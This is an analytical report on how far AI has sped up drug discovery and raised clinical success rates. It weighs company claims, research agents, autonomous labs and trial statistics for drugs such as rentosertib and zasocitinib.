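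Anthropic has also moved into biology. It formed a research group in the spring of 2026 and opened a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. It bought Coefficient Bio, a drug discovery start-up of about ten people, for $400 million, according to GEN's *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery*.

These sums reflect investors' expectations, which could be wrong. At Deloitte's average development cost of $2.67 billion per drug, Isomorphic would have to bring roughly three drugs to market with its $7.7 billion to match the industry. Drug companies also spent more without getting more medicines for most of the period that Eroom's law describes.

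Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia, an Isomorphic investor, told NDTV that the company had found scaling laws for its models, meaning that their performance improves predictably with more computing power and data. This is a better argument than the size of the funding round because, if he is right, part of drug design depends on progress in AI. But the laws describe how well the models predict, and better predictions speed up research only if the lack of them was slowing it down. Rohan Ganesh, who invests in similar companies, told GEN that an accurate model is "meaningless" unless it changes how fast drugs get through trials or how often they succeed.

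How often scientists use AI is weak evidence of whether it speeds up research. They may use it for tasks that never delayed a project, or spend the time they save on projects that fail. The number of AI-enabled drugs in clinical trials is a more direct measure, and it has grown slowly. In March 2026, researchers counted 129, up from about 117 eight months earlier, according to CNA. But work on those drugs began years ago, so the count mostly reflects older AI tools.

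### What drug companies say they have gained

Companies have begun to report how much time AI saves them. The table combines figures from the Reuters interviews and AstraZeneca's claim in Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI's 'measurable impact'*.

| Company | Work | Time before | Time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis | From project start to drug candidate | 3 years | 18 to 24 months | 1.5 to 2 times |
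| Novo Nordisk | Designing, making and testing molecules | About 8 cycles of 8 weeks | 3 cycles of 4 weeks | 5.3 times |
| AstraZeneca | Finding promising molecular structures | Not stated | Half as long | 2 times |
| Sanofi (forecast for the next two years) | Early discovery | Not stated | 20% to 25% less | 1.25 to 1.33 times |

Novo Nordisk's figure is the largest. If the cycles follow one another without gaps,

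*before: 8 × 8 = 64 weeks*

*after: 3 × 4 = 12 weeks*

The company would save a year on each molecule. AI could plausibly explain the smaller number of cycles, since chemists have fewer compounds to try if a program predicts which ones will work. The shorter cycles are harder to credit to AI, because a faster supplier or a few more chemists could have the same effect. If the cycles had stayed at their old length, three of them would take 24 weeks, and the speed-up would be about 2.7 times instead of 5.3.

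Nobody knows what would have happened without AI, because no company has reported on a control group. For example, the crowding onto familiar targets that Bruce Booth describes could shorten the average project even if the software contributed nothing.

The companies also haven't defined what they are timing. A project might start when a scientist suggests a target or when a committee approves a budget, and a molecule that one company calls a drug candidate might need another six months of work at another. Sanofi expects to save only a quarter of its time over two years, while Novo Nordisk says it has already saved four fifths, but this may be because Sanofi's figure covers all early discovery and Novo Nordisk's covers only the design cycles.

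Even an honest average can mislead if it leaves out unfinished projects. A company that began using AI two years ago cannot yet have finished an AI-assisted project that takes three years, so its finished AI-assisted projects will average under two years whether or not AI helped. This error could produce an improvement about the size of Novartis's, though nothing shows that Novartis made this error.

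No independent group has checked these claims, and the companies have reasons to make them. AstraZeneca presented its figure to investors, who now expect drug companies to use AI. Sanofi says AI let it skip a study to choose the dose of lunsekimig, an asthma treatment, and that this saved at least a year. This claim is easier to check than an average because outsiders can see whether a company ran a study. But it covers only one drug, and Sanofi may lose more than a year if the dose turns out to be wrong.

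Outside observers have been less impressed. McKinsey's *How pharma is rewriting the AI playbook* says drug makers had yet to see substantially shorter timelines or better success rates, although it appears to date from 2025, before most of these claims. In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz describes a paper he wrote with Andreas Bender, Jack Scannell and others on why AI is so visible in the industry but not in its productivity statistics. They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage, and found that better success in Phase II would help most. Much AI work happens far earlier, and Shaywitz suggests this is because data are plentiful there.

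The clearest savings may be in administration. BioSpace's *AI Is Changing Pharma's Bottom Line Now* reports that Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said AI was the main reason the company had become more productive as it cut billions of dollars in costs. John Wu of the consulting firm BCG told BioSpace there was not yet proof that AI could uncover new biology.

### Research agents

Research agents are meant to supply that new biology. The largest demonstration so far is the Virtual Biotech, which Stanford University researchers described in *Science* in September 2026. A language-model agent acting as chief scientific officer divides a question among specialist agents in subjects such as genetics or drug safety. Another agent reviews their methods and sends weak work back. People still take part, and Scripps AI Enablement's *The Virtual Biotech* classifies the system as semi-autonomous.

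The researchers asked what distinguishes drugs that succeed from drugs that fail. They gave the system data on 55,984 clinical trials, and it assigned 37,075 agents to read one trial each. Each agent looked for the trial's result in the official registry, then in published papers, then in sources such as company announcements, and recorded it in a standard form. According to Spider's Web's *Mają 37 tys. pracowników. Nie zatrudniają ani jednego człowieka* (2026), the agents finished in about six hours, while a single agent would have needed 1,839 hours.

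That 300-fold difference comes from using many agents at once, so it is not a comparison with people. But 1,839 hours is about three minutes a trial. A person who needed an hour for each would take more than 18 years of full-time work, so the agents probably made possible a study that few teams would have attempted without them.

The researchers found that drugs did better when their targets were active mainly in particular types of cell and tended to be either on or off, rather than active to varying degrees. Business Today reports that such drugs were 40% more likely to move from Phase I to Phase II and 48% more likely to reach the market, with 32% fewer adverse events. A plausible reason is that a drug whose target is absent from most of the body has fewer ways to do harm.

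The practical gain would be smaller than 48%, because companies already use many such targets. Suppose 8% of drugs entering trials reach the market, and half of those entering act on targets of this kind. The success rates would then be about 9.5% for those drugs and 6.5% for the rest, so a company that switched entirely to the better targets would get about a fifth more medicines. This assumes that the targets caused the difference, which they may not have. Companies could have chosen specific targets more often for diseases that were easier to treat, although the pattern appeared across several kinds of disease. Agents that examine many features will also find some that correlate with success only by chance. The researchers could check for this by applying the rule to trials that have not yet finished.

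The Stanford team also asked the system to propose a treatment for lung cancer, using only information from before January 2025. It suggested attaching a toxic drug to an antibody that binds to the protein B7-H3. In August 2025 the FDA gave a drug of this type a breakthrough designation, which speeds up development, and the team presented this as independent validation.

The validation is weak because the idea was not new. The description fits ifinatamab deruxtecan, from Daiichi Sankyo and Merck, which received that designation in August 2025 but had been in human trials since 2019. The agents could have found the strategy in published work, or the underlying language model could have learned it in training. The agents' explanation, that connective-tissue cells carrying B7-H3 suppress the immune response around tumours, may be new. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* calls the system's results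 hypotheses that need further testing, and the team plans to test other targets in the laboratory.

Robin, an agent system from the non-profit FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and one of the compounds it proposed was ripasudil, an eye drop that doctors already use for another condition. Laboratory tests in cells supported the idea, according to BioSpace's *Biopharma R&D needs 'structural redesign' to maximize AI impact*, but nobody has shown that ripasudil helps patients' sight.

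### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

Anthropic's laboratory announced its first result in September 2026. The laboratory's AI agents had searched DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked 20 for closer study. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent found a row of short, repeated DNA sequences beside a reverse transcriptase gene and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic named it ART.

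Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave Claude only high-level direction. People carried out all the laboratory experiments. Scientists already knew of the enzyme itself, as The Indian Express notes in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, so Anthropic claims to have discovered only the wider system. Nobody knows what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the work when Anthropic announced it. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in a comment that Anthropic released.

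Anthropic estimates that the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. If all 950 agents ran throughout, they used about 20,000 agent-hours to replace perhaps a few hundred hours of expert work. That could still be worthwhile if the computing was cheap and the expert was busy, but we can't tell without knowing the computing cost.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the group had shared its research with Claude. Mestre says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 experimental data that Claude later used. He had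 uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

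Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. An independent auditor could search Claude's training data for Mestre's drafts and read the agents' logs to see how they reached the result. If Anthropic is right, Claude found the system without help, which would be impressive even though people had found it first.

The dispute matters less for the question of speed. By Mestre's account, he noticed the enzymes soon after the data appeared and then spent four years trying to understand them. Anthropic's agents found them in 21 hours, but the company has only begun trying to understand them. Turning such a discovery into a tool like CRISPR also requires experiments to find a use for it.

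### Autonomous laboratories

Experiments are slow even when the scientist knows exactly what to do. In *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, Malina, a machine learning engineer at the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, estimates that a simple experiment on bacteria takes a few days and costs less than $100, while a full cycle of drug research in mice is hard to complete in less than two to four weeks or for less than $1,000. When cells fail to grow, the cause might be a badly mixed nutrient, an uneven incubator or a chance mutation, and ruling out each one may take days. A programmer can check a comparable list of possible causes in minutes.

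An autonomous laboratory connects AI to robots so that it can run experiments and use the results to plan more. In the best-known case, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 in such a laboratory to look for cheaper mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. OpenAI reported a cost 40% lower than with the best earlier method. People still prepared and loaded the materials and supervised the process, and the result applied to one protein.

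The 36,000 experiments took place in six rounds of about 6,000 each, so the AI had only a few chances to learn from its results. Robots can enlarge a round much more easily than they can shorten it. Large rounds suit problems with many possible recipes and a quick measurement. They would help less in a study of ageing in mice, where the experimenter may have to wait two years before choosing what to try next.

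Some delays have little to do with biology. Malina complains that contract laboratories can take days to quote a price and that customers often have to send several emails to locate their samples. Faster services exist. One company reads small loops of DNA overnight for $15, and another guarantees binding results for designed proteins within three weeks. If each result took the full three weeks, an AI agent that waited for one before starting the next round could complete at most 17 rounds in a year, and making the agent think faster would add hardly any. Better management could therefore speed up some research as much as better AI could, and would make the AI more useful.

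Anthropic is studying whether AI can run laboratory robots with little human involvement, according to The Insider. Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate equipment. Safety rules may slow this work. Anthropic blocks protein design and other sensitive biology on its Claude Fable 5 model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, and is building a system to give vetted scientists access.

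### A randomised trial with beginners

The best evidence on whether AI helps people do laboratory work comes from a trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They designed it to study biological risk, but it also shows how to test whether AI speeds up research. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of harmless laboratory tasks using the internet, either with or without language models.

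Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it, so one participant could have reversed the result. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

The individual tasks provide more information because more people completed them. In an analysis they chose after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. Small effects, and the uncertainty about them, can grow over a sequence of tasks. If someone had to complete three such tasks and the effect was the same on each, the estimate would become 2.7, with a range from 0.4 to 18, which is too wide to show much about AI's effect on a whole project.

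The participants used models from mid-2025, and SecureBio and RAND later found that these models often gave them bad advice. Models have improved a great deal since. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so nobody yet knows whether beginners would do better with them.

Results from beginners also don't show how much AI helps professional scientists. It might help experienced biologists more, because they can spot bad suggestions and have the practical skill the beginners lacked, or less, if they already know most of the information the model would provide.

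### An experiment that would measure acceleration

A drug company could measure the effect by randomly assigning its projects, rather than its scientists, to different AI systems. A group without AI would be hard to maintain, because staff already use it and some would probably continue. The company could instead give some projects the latest model and others the model from two years earlier. That comparison would also test more directly whether better AI makes the research go faster.

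Before starting, the company would publish its definition of a drug candidate. Outside scientists who did not know which AI a project had used would decide when each project met that definition. The analysis would include projects that failed or were still running, so that it did not count only the quick ones. Both groups would have the same budgets and equally difficult targets.

The number of projects required depends on how much their durations vary. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of project time, and *r* is the time with the newer model divided by the time with the older one, each group needs roughly

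*n ≈ 16σ² / (ln r)²*

This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level. Suppose a typical project takes between two thirds and one and a half times the median, so that *σ* is about 0.4. Detecting a 20% saving in time, the low end of Sanofi's forecast, would take about 50 projects in each group. Sanofi says it has more than 100 programmes, so it could in principle run the trial alone if enough of them were just starting. Detecting the halving that AstraZeneca claims would take only about six projects in each group, though a few unusual projects could distort the result of a trial that small.

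The company could also give half the projects in each group priority access to laboratory robots. This would require more projects but would help show what was slowing them down. If the newer model saved time only in projects with that access, slow laboratory work had been keeping the other projects from benefiting from the model.

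## Whether drugs made with AI succeed more often in patients

Drugs made with AI seem to pass Phase I more often than other drugs, but nobody has shown that they do better in Phase II, where many more drugs fail. The most widely cited analysis covers only ten completed Phase II trials, too few to tell a large benefit from none. By mid-November 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

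### Which drugs count

Companies use the term "AI-discovered" loosely, and it has no regulatory definition. Sometimes software proposes both the target and the molecule, as Insilico's did for rentosertib, and sometimes it only helps chemists choose among compounds they might have made anyway. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* therefore lists what AI contributed to each drug.

The number of AI-made drugs in human trials depends heavily on how they are defined. For 2023, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives 67, while *Development and application of artificial intelligence in traditional Chinese medicine* gives 102, including five in Phase III. The trade outlet Medspark counted roughly two dozen late that year, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI. By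 early 2026 Medspark counted more than 173, which would mean sevenfold growth in little more than two years.

The count reached 129 drugs in March 2026, only about 12 more than eight months earlier, which suggests much slower growth. The drugs belong to 69 companies, and most are in early trials, according to *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a Reuters article reprinted by Ya Libnan. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor at the University of Chicago, was on the team that made the count. He declared no financial ties to industry when he presented *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets* at a 2026 conference. That analysis covered 117 drugs, of which 60 had completed Phase I and only eight Phase II.

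An AI drug has already been approved, if the definition is loose enough to include existing drugs for which AI found a new use. In 2020 BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Trials confirmed that it helped patients, and the FDA authorised and later approved this use. *Precision oncology in the age of AI* lists baricitinib among "AI enabled therapeutics", although chemists had designed the drug without BenevolentAI's help.

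### The reported success rates

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) published the first analysis of how drugs from companies built around AI perform in clinical trials, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They found that 80 to 90% passed Phase I, compared with historical averages of 40 to 65%. They argued that AI is very good at designing or finding molecules with the properties a drug needs. In Phase II the success rate was about 40%, based on only ten trials.

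The IQVIA Institute later compared programmes at small companies, counting as AI programmes only those in which it had verified that AI was involved. Roland reports that 75% of these AI programmes passed Phase I over the most recent three years, substantially more than programmes without AI at companies of similar size. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to analyse.

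Both results fit Daphne Koller's view that most drugs fail because they act on the wrong target, a mistake that Phase I trials seldom reveal.

Whether 40% is a good success rate in Phase II depends on how often other drugs succeed. *2026 Healthcare Outlook* (Wright, DeGagne and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment data company PitchBook, describes the 40% as in line with historical averages. But a table in the same report compares it with an industry average of 29%, from a study of trials between 2011 and 2020, and calls the difference a 38% improvement. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* repeated the more favorable comparison. PitchBook also used the 40% to forecast that the likelihood of approval could rise from about 8% to 18%.

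In November 2026 the business news site PYMNTS reported an even larger advantage, with a Phase II success rate of 45% for companies built around AI and 29% for the whole industry. The 29% matches the average PitchBook used, but the 45% is unverified. It matches neither Jayatunga and colleagues' result nor IQVIA's, and PYMNTS describes the data behind it only as "limited". The figure may come from adding one success to four out of ten, which gives five out of 11, or 45%, but this is a guess.

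| Analysis | Phase I | Phase II | Completed Phase II programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues | 80% to 90% | About 40% | 10 |
| Roland, for IQVIA | 75% | About the same as similar companies | Not stated |
| PYMNTS (unverified) | Not stated | 45% | Not stated |
| Historical averages for all drugs | 40% to 65% | 29% to 40% | Many |

### How much ten trials can show

If four of ten programmes succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so AI could have halved the industry average of 29% or doubled it. Even if the true rate were 29%, four or more of ten programmes would succeed about a third of the time by chance. If one of the four had failed, the observed rate would have been 30%, almost exactly the average.

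To find out how many programmes would be enough, let *p₀* be the usual success rate and *p₁* the rate with AI. The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

*n = (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²*

With *p₀* at 29% and *p₁* at 45%, this comes to about 67 completed programmes. That assumes the 29% is exactly right for comparable drugs. If researchers had to measure that rate in a comparison group, they would need about 140 programmes in each group.

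IQVIA's finding that Phase II results were about equal also rests on a small sample. Roland argues that if AI were just pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II. The reasoning is sound, but only a large sample could reveal the extra failures. Suppose 50 of every 100 ordinary drugs pass Phase I, and 15 of those 50 (30%) pass Phase II. With AI, 75 of every 100 pass Phase I. If the extra 25 are all useless, 15 of the 75 pass Phase II, and the success rate falls to 20%.

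It would take about 150 completed programmes to reliably distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one. Roland says IQVIA's sample was relatively small, so its data probably can't rule out that AI got more drugs into Phase II without producing any more that worked.

### Whether the comparison is fair

A larger sample would not show whether AI improves success rates if AI companies choose easier projects. In the IQVIA sample, companies most often used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. Earlier drugs may have shown that acting on such a target is safe, which would raise the Phase I success rate whether or not AI designed the molecule. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues for this explanation.

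Familiar targets should also help in Phase II, at least when an earlier drug has shown that they matter in the disease. If AI companies favour such targets and still do no better than average, their Phase II record is weaker than it looks. But AI companies also work disproportionately on cancer, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, and cancer drugs fail especially often, which biases the comparison against AI companies. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with others that treat the same disease and have equally well-tested targets.

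Funding also affects which drugs advance, because a company can move a drug into Phase II only if it can pay for the trial. PitchBook says that investors value companies built around AI about twice as highly as other drug companies. IQVIA compared companies of similar size, but a well-funded small company may continue with a drug that a poorer one would drop.

The success rate can also depend on how success is defined. Recursion tested REC-994 in people with cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that the drug was safe but showed little evidence of working. Yet IntuitionLabs reports that lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 while cutting back its projects. An analyst could count the trial as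 a success because it found the drug safe, or as a failure because the company abandoned the drug. With only ten trials, reclassifying one changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

Many of the results Jayatunga and colleagues used came from the companies rather than from independent registries. Companies announce good results more readily than bad ones, which may have made AI drugs look more successful than they were.

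*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Haque, who helped compile the count of AI drugs, told Reuters that he did not know whether they would succeed more often. The people who published rentosertib's Phase II results had good reason to promote AI, but their paper said that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others.

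### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most important case because AI helped choose both the molecule and its target, TNIK. In its Phase IIa trial, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Xu and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025.

The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were roughly as common with the drug as with the placebo, though some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which the disease normally reduces over time. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in those on placebo.

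But that comparison involved only 18 patients on the drug and 17 on placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the change was 10.9 to 185.9 mL with the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 mL with the placebo. A rough interval for the difference between them is

*98.4 − (−20.3) ± √(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 119 ± 130 mL*

where 87.5 and 95.9 are half the widths of the two intervals. The true effect could be anything from a slight harm to a benefit of about 250 mL. The other schedules give some reassurance, because lung capacity tended to improve more at higher doses. Still, the trial lasted only 12 weeks, and the most quoted figure comes from the best of three dosing schedules. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, calls the result promising but in need of confirmation in more patients.

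The Phase III trial should provide that confirmation. Its first patient received a dose in September 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Insilico plans to enrol about 320 people at 47 centres in China and compare a year of treatment against a placebo. The official registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

If the groups are equal in size and patients vary as much as they did in Phase IIa, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 60 mL, half the earlier estimate of 119 mL. Patients will probably vary more after a year than after 12 weeks, so the difference may need to be larger to give the same chance of detection. But the trial should detect a benefit anywhere near 119 mL.

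### Zasocitinib and the argument over its label

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill designed with the help of Schrödinger's software. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it and sold it to the Japanese company Takeda. In two Phase III trials, 69 to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The FDA expects to decide on the drug in the first quarter of 2027.

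If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will probably call it the first AI drug. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The simulation may have mattered more than the machine learning, but Nimbus has not published a comparison that would separate their contributions.

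The target was also well established. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a protein that helps drive inflammation, and the FDA approved another TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, for psoriasis in 2022. Zasocitinib's success therefore doesn't show whether AI can choose targets, but it may be evidence that AI can help design better molecules, since only about half of patients on deucravacitinib reached the same standard in its trials. Those trials enrolled different patients, so only a direct comparison would show which drug is better.

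Another similar drug in Phase III is GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma. Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly to its target and last longer in the body, so patients would need an injection only every six months. An approved asthma antibody already blocks the same target, TSLP. GB-0895 could be a real improvement for patients even if AI discovered nothing new about asthma.

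### The failures

The first AI-designed drug to enter human trials was DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in January 2020. The British company Exscientia and its partner, now called Sumitomo Pharma, said that the early research had taken less than a year instead of the usual four and a half. They dropped the drug in 2022 after Phase I, so patients did not benefit from the faster research.

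BenevolentAI's BEN-2293, an ointment for eczema, was safe but did not reduce itching or inflammation in a Phase IIa trial of 91 adults, IntuitionLabs reports. BenevolentAI then cut about 180 jobs. The trial result fits the wider pattern of AI drugs that people tolerate but that don't treat the disease.

VRG50635 is closer to a test of whether AI can choose targets, because Verge Genomics used AI to find the drug's target for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the drug never got past an early-stage trial. Verge had hoped it would lower levels of neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerves release into the blood, but levels rose in patients on the drug. Verge has since shifted from developing its own drugs towards selling partners the use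 of its AI.

This failure does not support the idea that AI can find the right target where people have struggled, but it also does not prove that the AI's target was wrong. Many other drugs for ALS have failed, and treatment may have begun after too many nerves had died.

AI-designed molecules can also be unsafe. Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921, a cancer drug, in August 2025 after two patients in Phase I died from causes related to the treatment.

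| Drug | What AI helped with | Target | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Choosing the molecule | Proven in psoriasis | Succeeded in Phase III, awaiting FDA decision |
| GB-0895 | Improving the antibody | Proven in asthma | In Phase III |
| DSP-1181 | Designing the molecule | Already known | Dropped after Phase I |
| Rentosertib | Choosing the target and designing the molecule | New to the disease | Promising in a small Phase IIa trial, now in Phase III |
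| VRG50635 | Choosing the target | New to the disease | Failed in an early trial |

The only drug in the table that has succeeded in Phase III acts on a target that another medicine had already proven. A few cases can't establish a rule, but they are what we would expect if AI were better at designing molecules than at understanding disease.

### Which results would change the picture

Zasocitinib's approval should change the assessment least, even though it would attract the most attention, because its Phase III results are already public and the FDA approves about nine in ten drugs that companies submit. A rejection would be more surprising, but it might reflect a safety or manufacturing problem unrelated to AI.

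We would learn somewhat more from GB-0895. Its two trials will each enrol 786 people, and according to the registry, the main results are due in late 2028 or early 2029. Good results would show that AI can help engineer an antibody that lasts for months, but not that drugs made with AI succeed more often in general.

Phase II results from many drugs are better evidence on the success rate. Suppose that, before seeing any results, someone thinks the true rate for AI drugs is equally likely to be 29% or 45%. Each success makes 45% more plausible, and each failure makes it less so:

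*odds of 45% over 29% = (0.45 / 0.29)^successes × (0.55 / 0.71)^failures*

The four successes in ten trials raise the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 56%. Results from the next 20 programmes could change that probability much more.

| Phase II results | Probability that the true rate is 45% rather than 29% |
|---|---|
| 4 of the first 10 succeed | 56% |
| Then 6 of the next 20 succeed | 33% |
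| Then 9 of the next 20 succeed | 80% |
| Then 12 of the next 20 succeed | 97% |

No single Phase II result would change the 56% probability by more than about ten percentage points, so press releases about individual drugs deserve less attention than they get. Even a clear rise in the success rate would not prove that AI caused it, because the companies might have chosen more familiar targets.

In Haque's analysis of 117 drugs, 52 had completed Phase I but not Phase II. Even if all 52 finished Phase II, the total would be 60 drugs, fewer than the 67 needed to tell a 45% success rate from a 29% one. Companies will abandon some of the 52 before then. Haque expects the number of AI drugs entering trials to rise sharply over the next one to three years, but those drugs will need several more years to complete Phase II.

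Rentosertib's Phase III trial tests whether AI can find a new target that helps patients at all. A clear benefit in 320 people would be strong evidence that it can, even though the drug also acts on other kinases involved in scarring. But a single result would be little evidence of how often AI chooses good targets. Rentosertib's target is the best example so far, so if the drug fails, the case that AI can find new targets that work will depend on drugs now at much earlier stages.

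## How much sooner new medicines could arrive

A new medicine takes about 12 years to develop, and roughly two thirds of that time comes after the first person takes a dose. AI's clearest gains so far have come before human trials begin, so when any medical transformation arrives depends largely on whether those trials can get shorter too.

### How long each stage takes

BIO, the trade association of the American biotechnology industry, reported in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors, 2011–2020* (2021) that an average programme took 10.5 years to get from Phase I to approval. The study divides that time into the four later stages in the table. The figure for early work comes from a Financial Times interview with Vas Narasimhan of Novartis, which the Israeli news site ynet summarised in November 2026.

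| Stage | Average duration |
|---|---|
| Finding a molecule and preparing it for human trials | 4 years |
| Phase I | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years |

These add up to 14.5 years, while Narasimhan puts the total at 12. A few very slow drugs raise an average more than a median. *Accelerating Drug Development*, by Smith, Hart and colleagues, gives a median of about eight years from the first Phase I trial to first approval, for drugs first approved anywhere in the world between 2020 and 2024. Adding four years of early work gives 12. An older article, *Getting pharmaceutical R&D back on target*, gives a total of just over 13 years, also with about four before human trials. Early work therefore takes 28% to 33% of the total, depending on the count used.

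A single Phase I trial may last only a few months, but the stage averages 2.3 years because companies often run several trials and wait between them. The gaps between trials typically add 17 months to a drug's development, according to IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025). Recruiting patients for a trial took another 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, an IQVIA executive reports in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

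### What faster discovery can save

Let *s* be the share of development time that AI can shorten, and *k* the factor by which it speeds up that share. The whole process then goes faster by a factor of

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)*

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *s*), however large *k* becomes. If AI can shorten only the early work, *s* is about one third, and even instant discovery would make development just 1.5 times as fast. The table applies the formula to a 12-year process.

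| Share of the time that AI can shorten | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third (early work only) | 10 years | 8.4 years | 8 years |
| One half | 9 years | 6.6 years | 6 years |
| Two thirds | 8 years | 4.8 years | 4 years |
| Nine tenths | 6.6 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |

Once discovery is ten times as fast, making it instant would save only another five months. Faster progress in AI would then hardly change how long a medicine takes to develop, unless AI also began to shorten trials.

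Narasimhan expects AI to cut the average development time from 12 years to eight within a decade. He told the Financial Times that AI already takes up to two years off the early work. If it can't save more than that there, trials and review would have to shrink from eight years to six. His forecast is more modest than Amodei's, but it would still require a reversal of the recent trend, since IQVIA found that clinical development got longer in 2025.

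### More medicines from the same number of trials

AI could also produce more medicines without speeding anything up, if fewer drugs failed. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, gives success rates from the data company Citeline for 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023. The likelihood of approval for a drug entering Phase I was

*0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067*

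or 6.7%, where the four numbers are the success rates in Phases I, II and III and at regulatory review. The next table shows what happens if Phase I success rises to 75%, the rate that Roland reports for AI programmes at small companies, or Phase II success rises to 45%, the unverified figure from PYMNTS. It also shows how many drugs have to enter each phase, on average, for one to win approval.

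| Change | Likelihood of approval | Enter Phase I | Enter Phase II | Enter Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 15.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Phase I success rises to 75% | 10.6% | 9.4 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Phase II success rises to 45% | 10.7% | 9.3 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Both | 17.0% | 5.9 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

Of the two single improvements, which look equal, the one in Phase II is worth more because it also spares companies Phase II trials of drugs that don't work. Santoro (2026) puts the average cost of a trial at $4 million in Phase I, $13 million in Phase II and at least $20 million in Phase III. At those prices, and with one trial per phase, the Phase I improvement would cut the cost of trials per approved drug by about 12%, and the Phase II improvement by about 30%.

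Santoro also describes an estimate by the consulting firm BCG that AI roughly doubles a drug's likelihood of approval, from 5–10% to 9–18%. BCG assumed that Phase III success would stay at its historical rate, an assumption not yet tested on any group of AI drugs.

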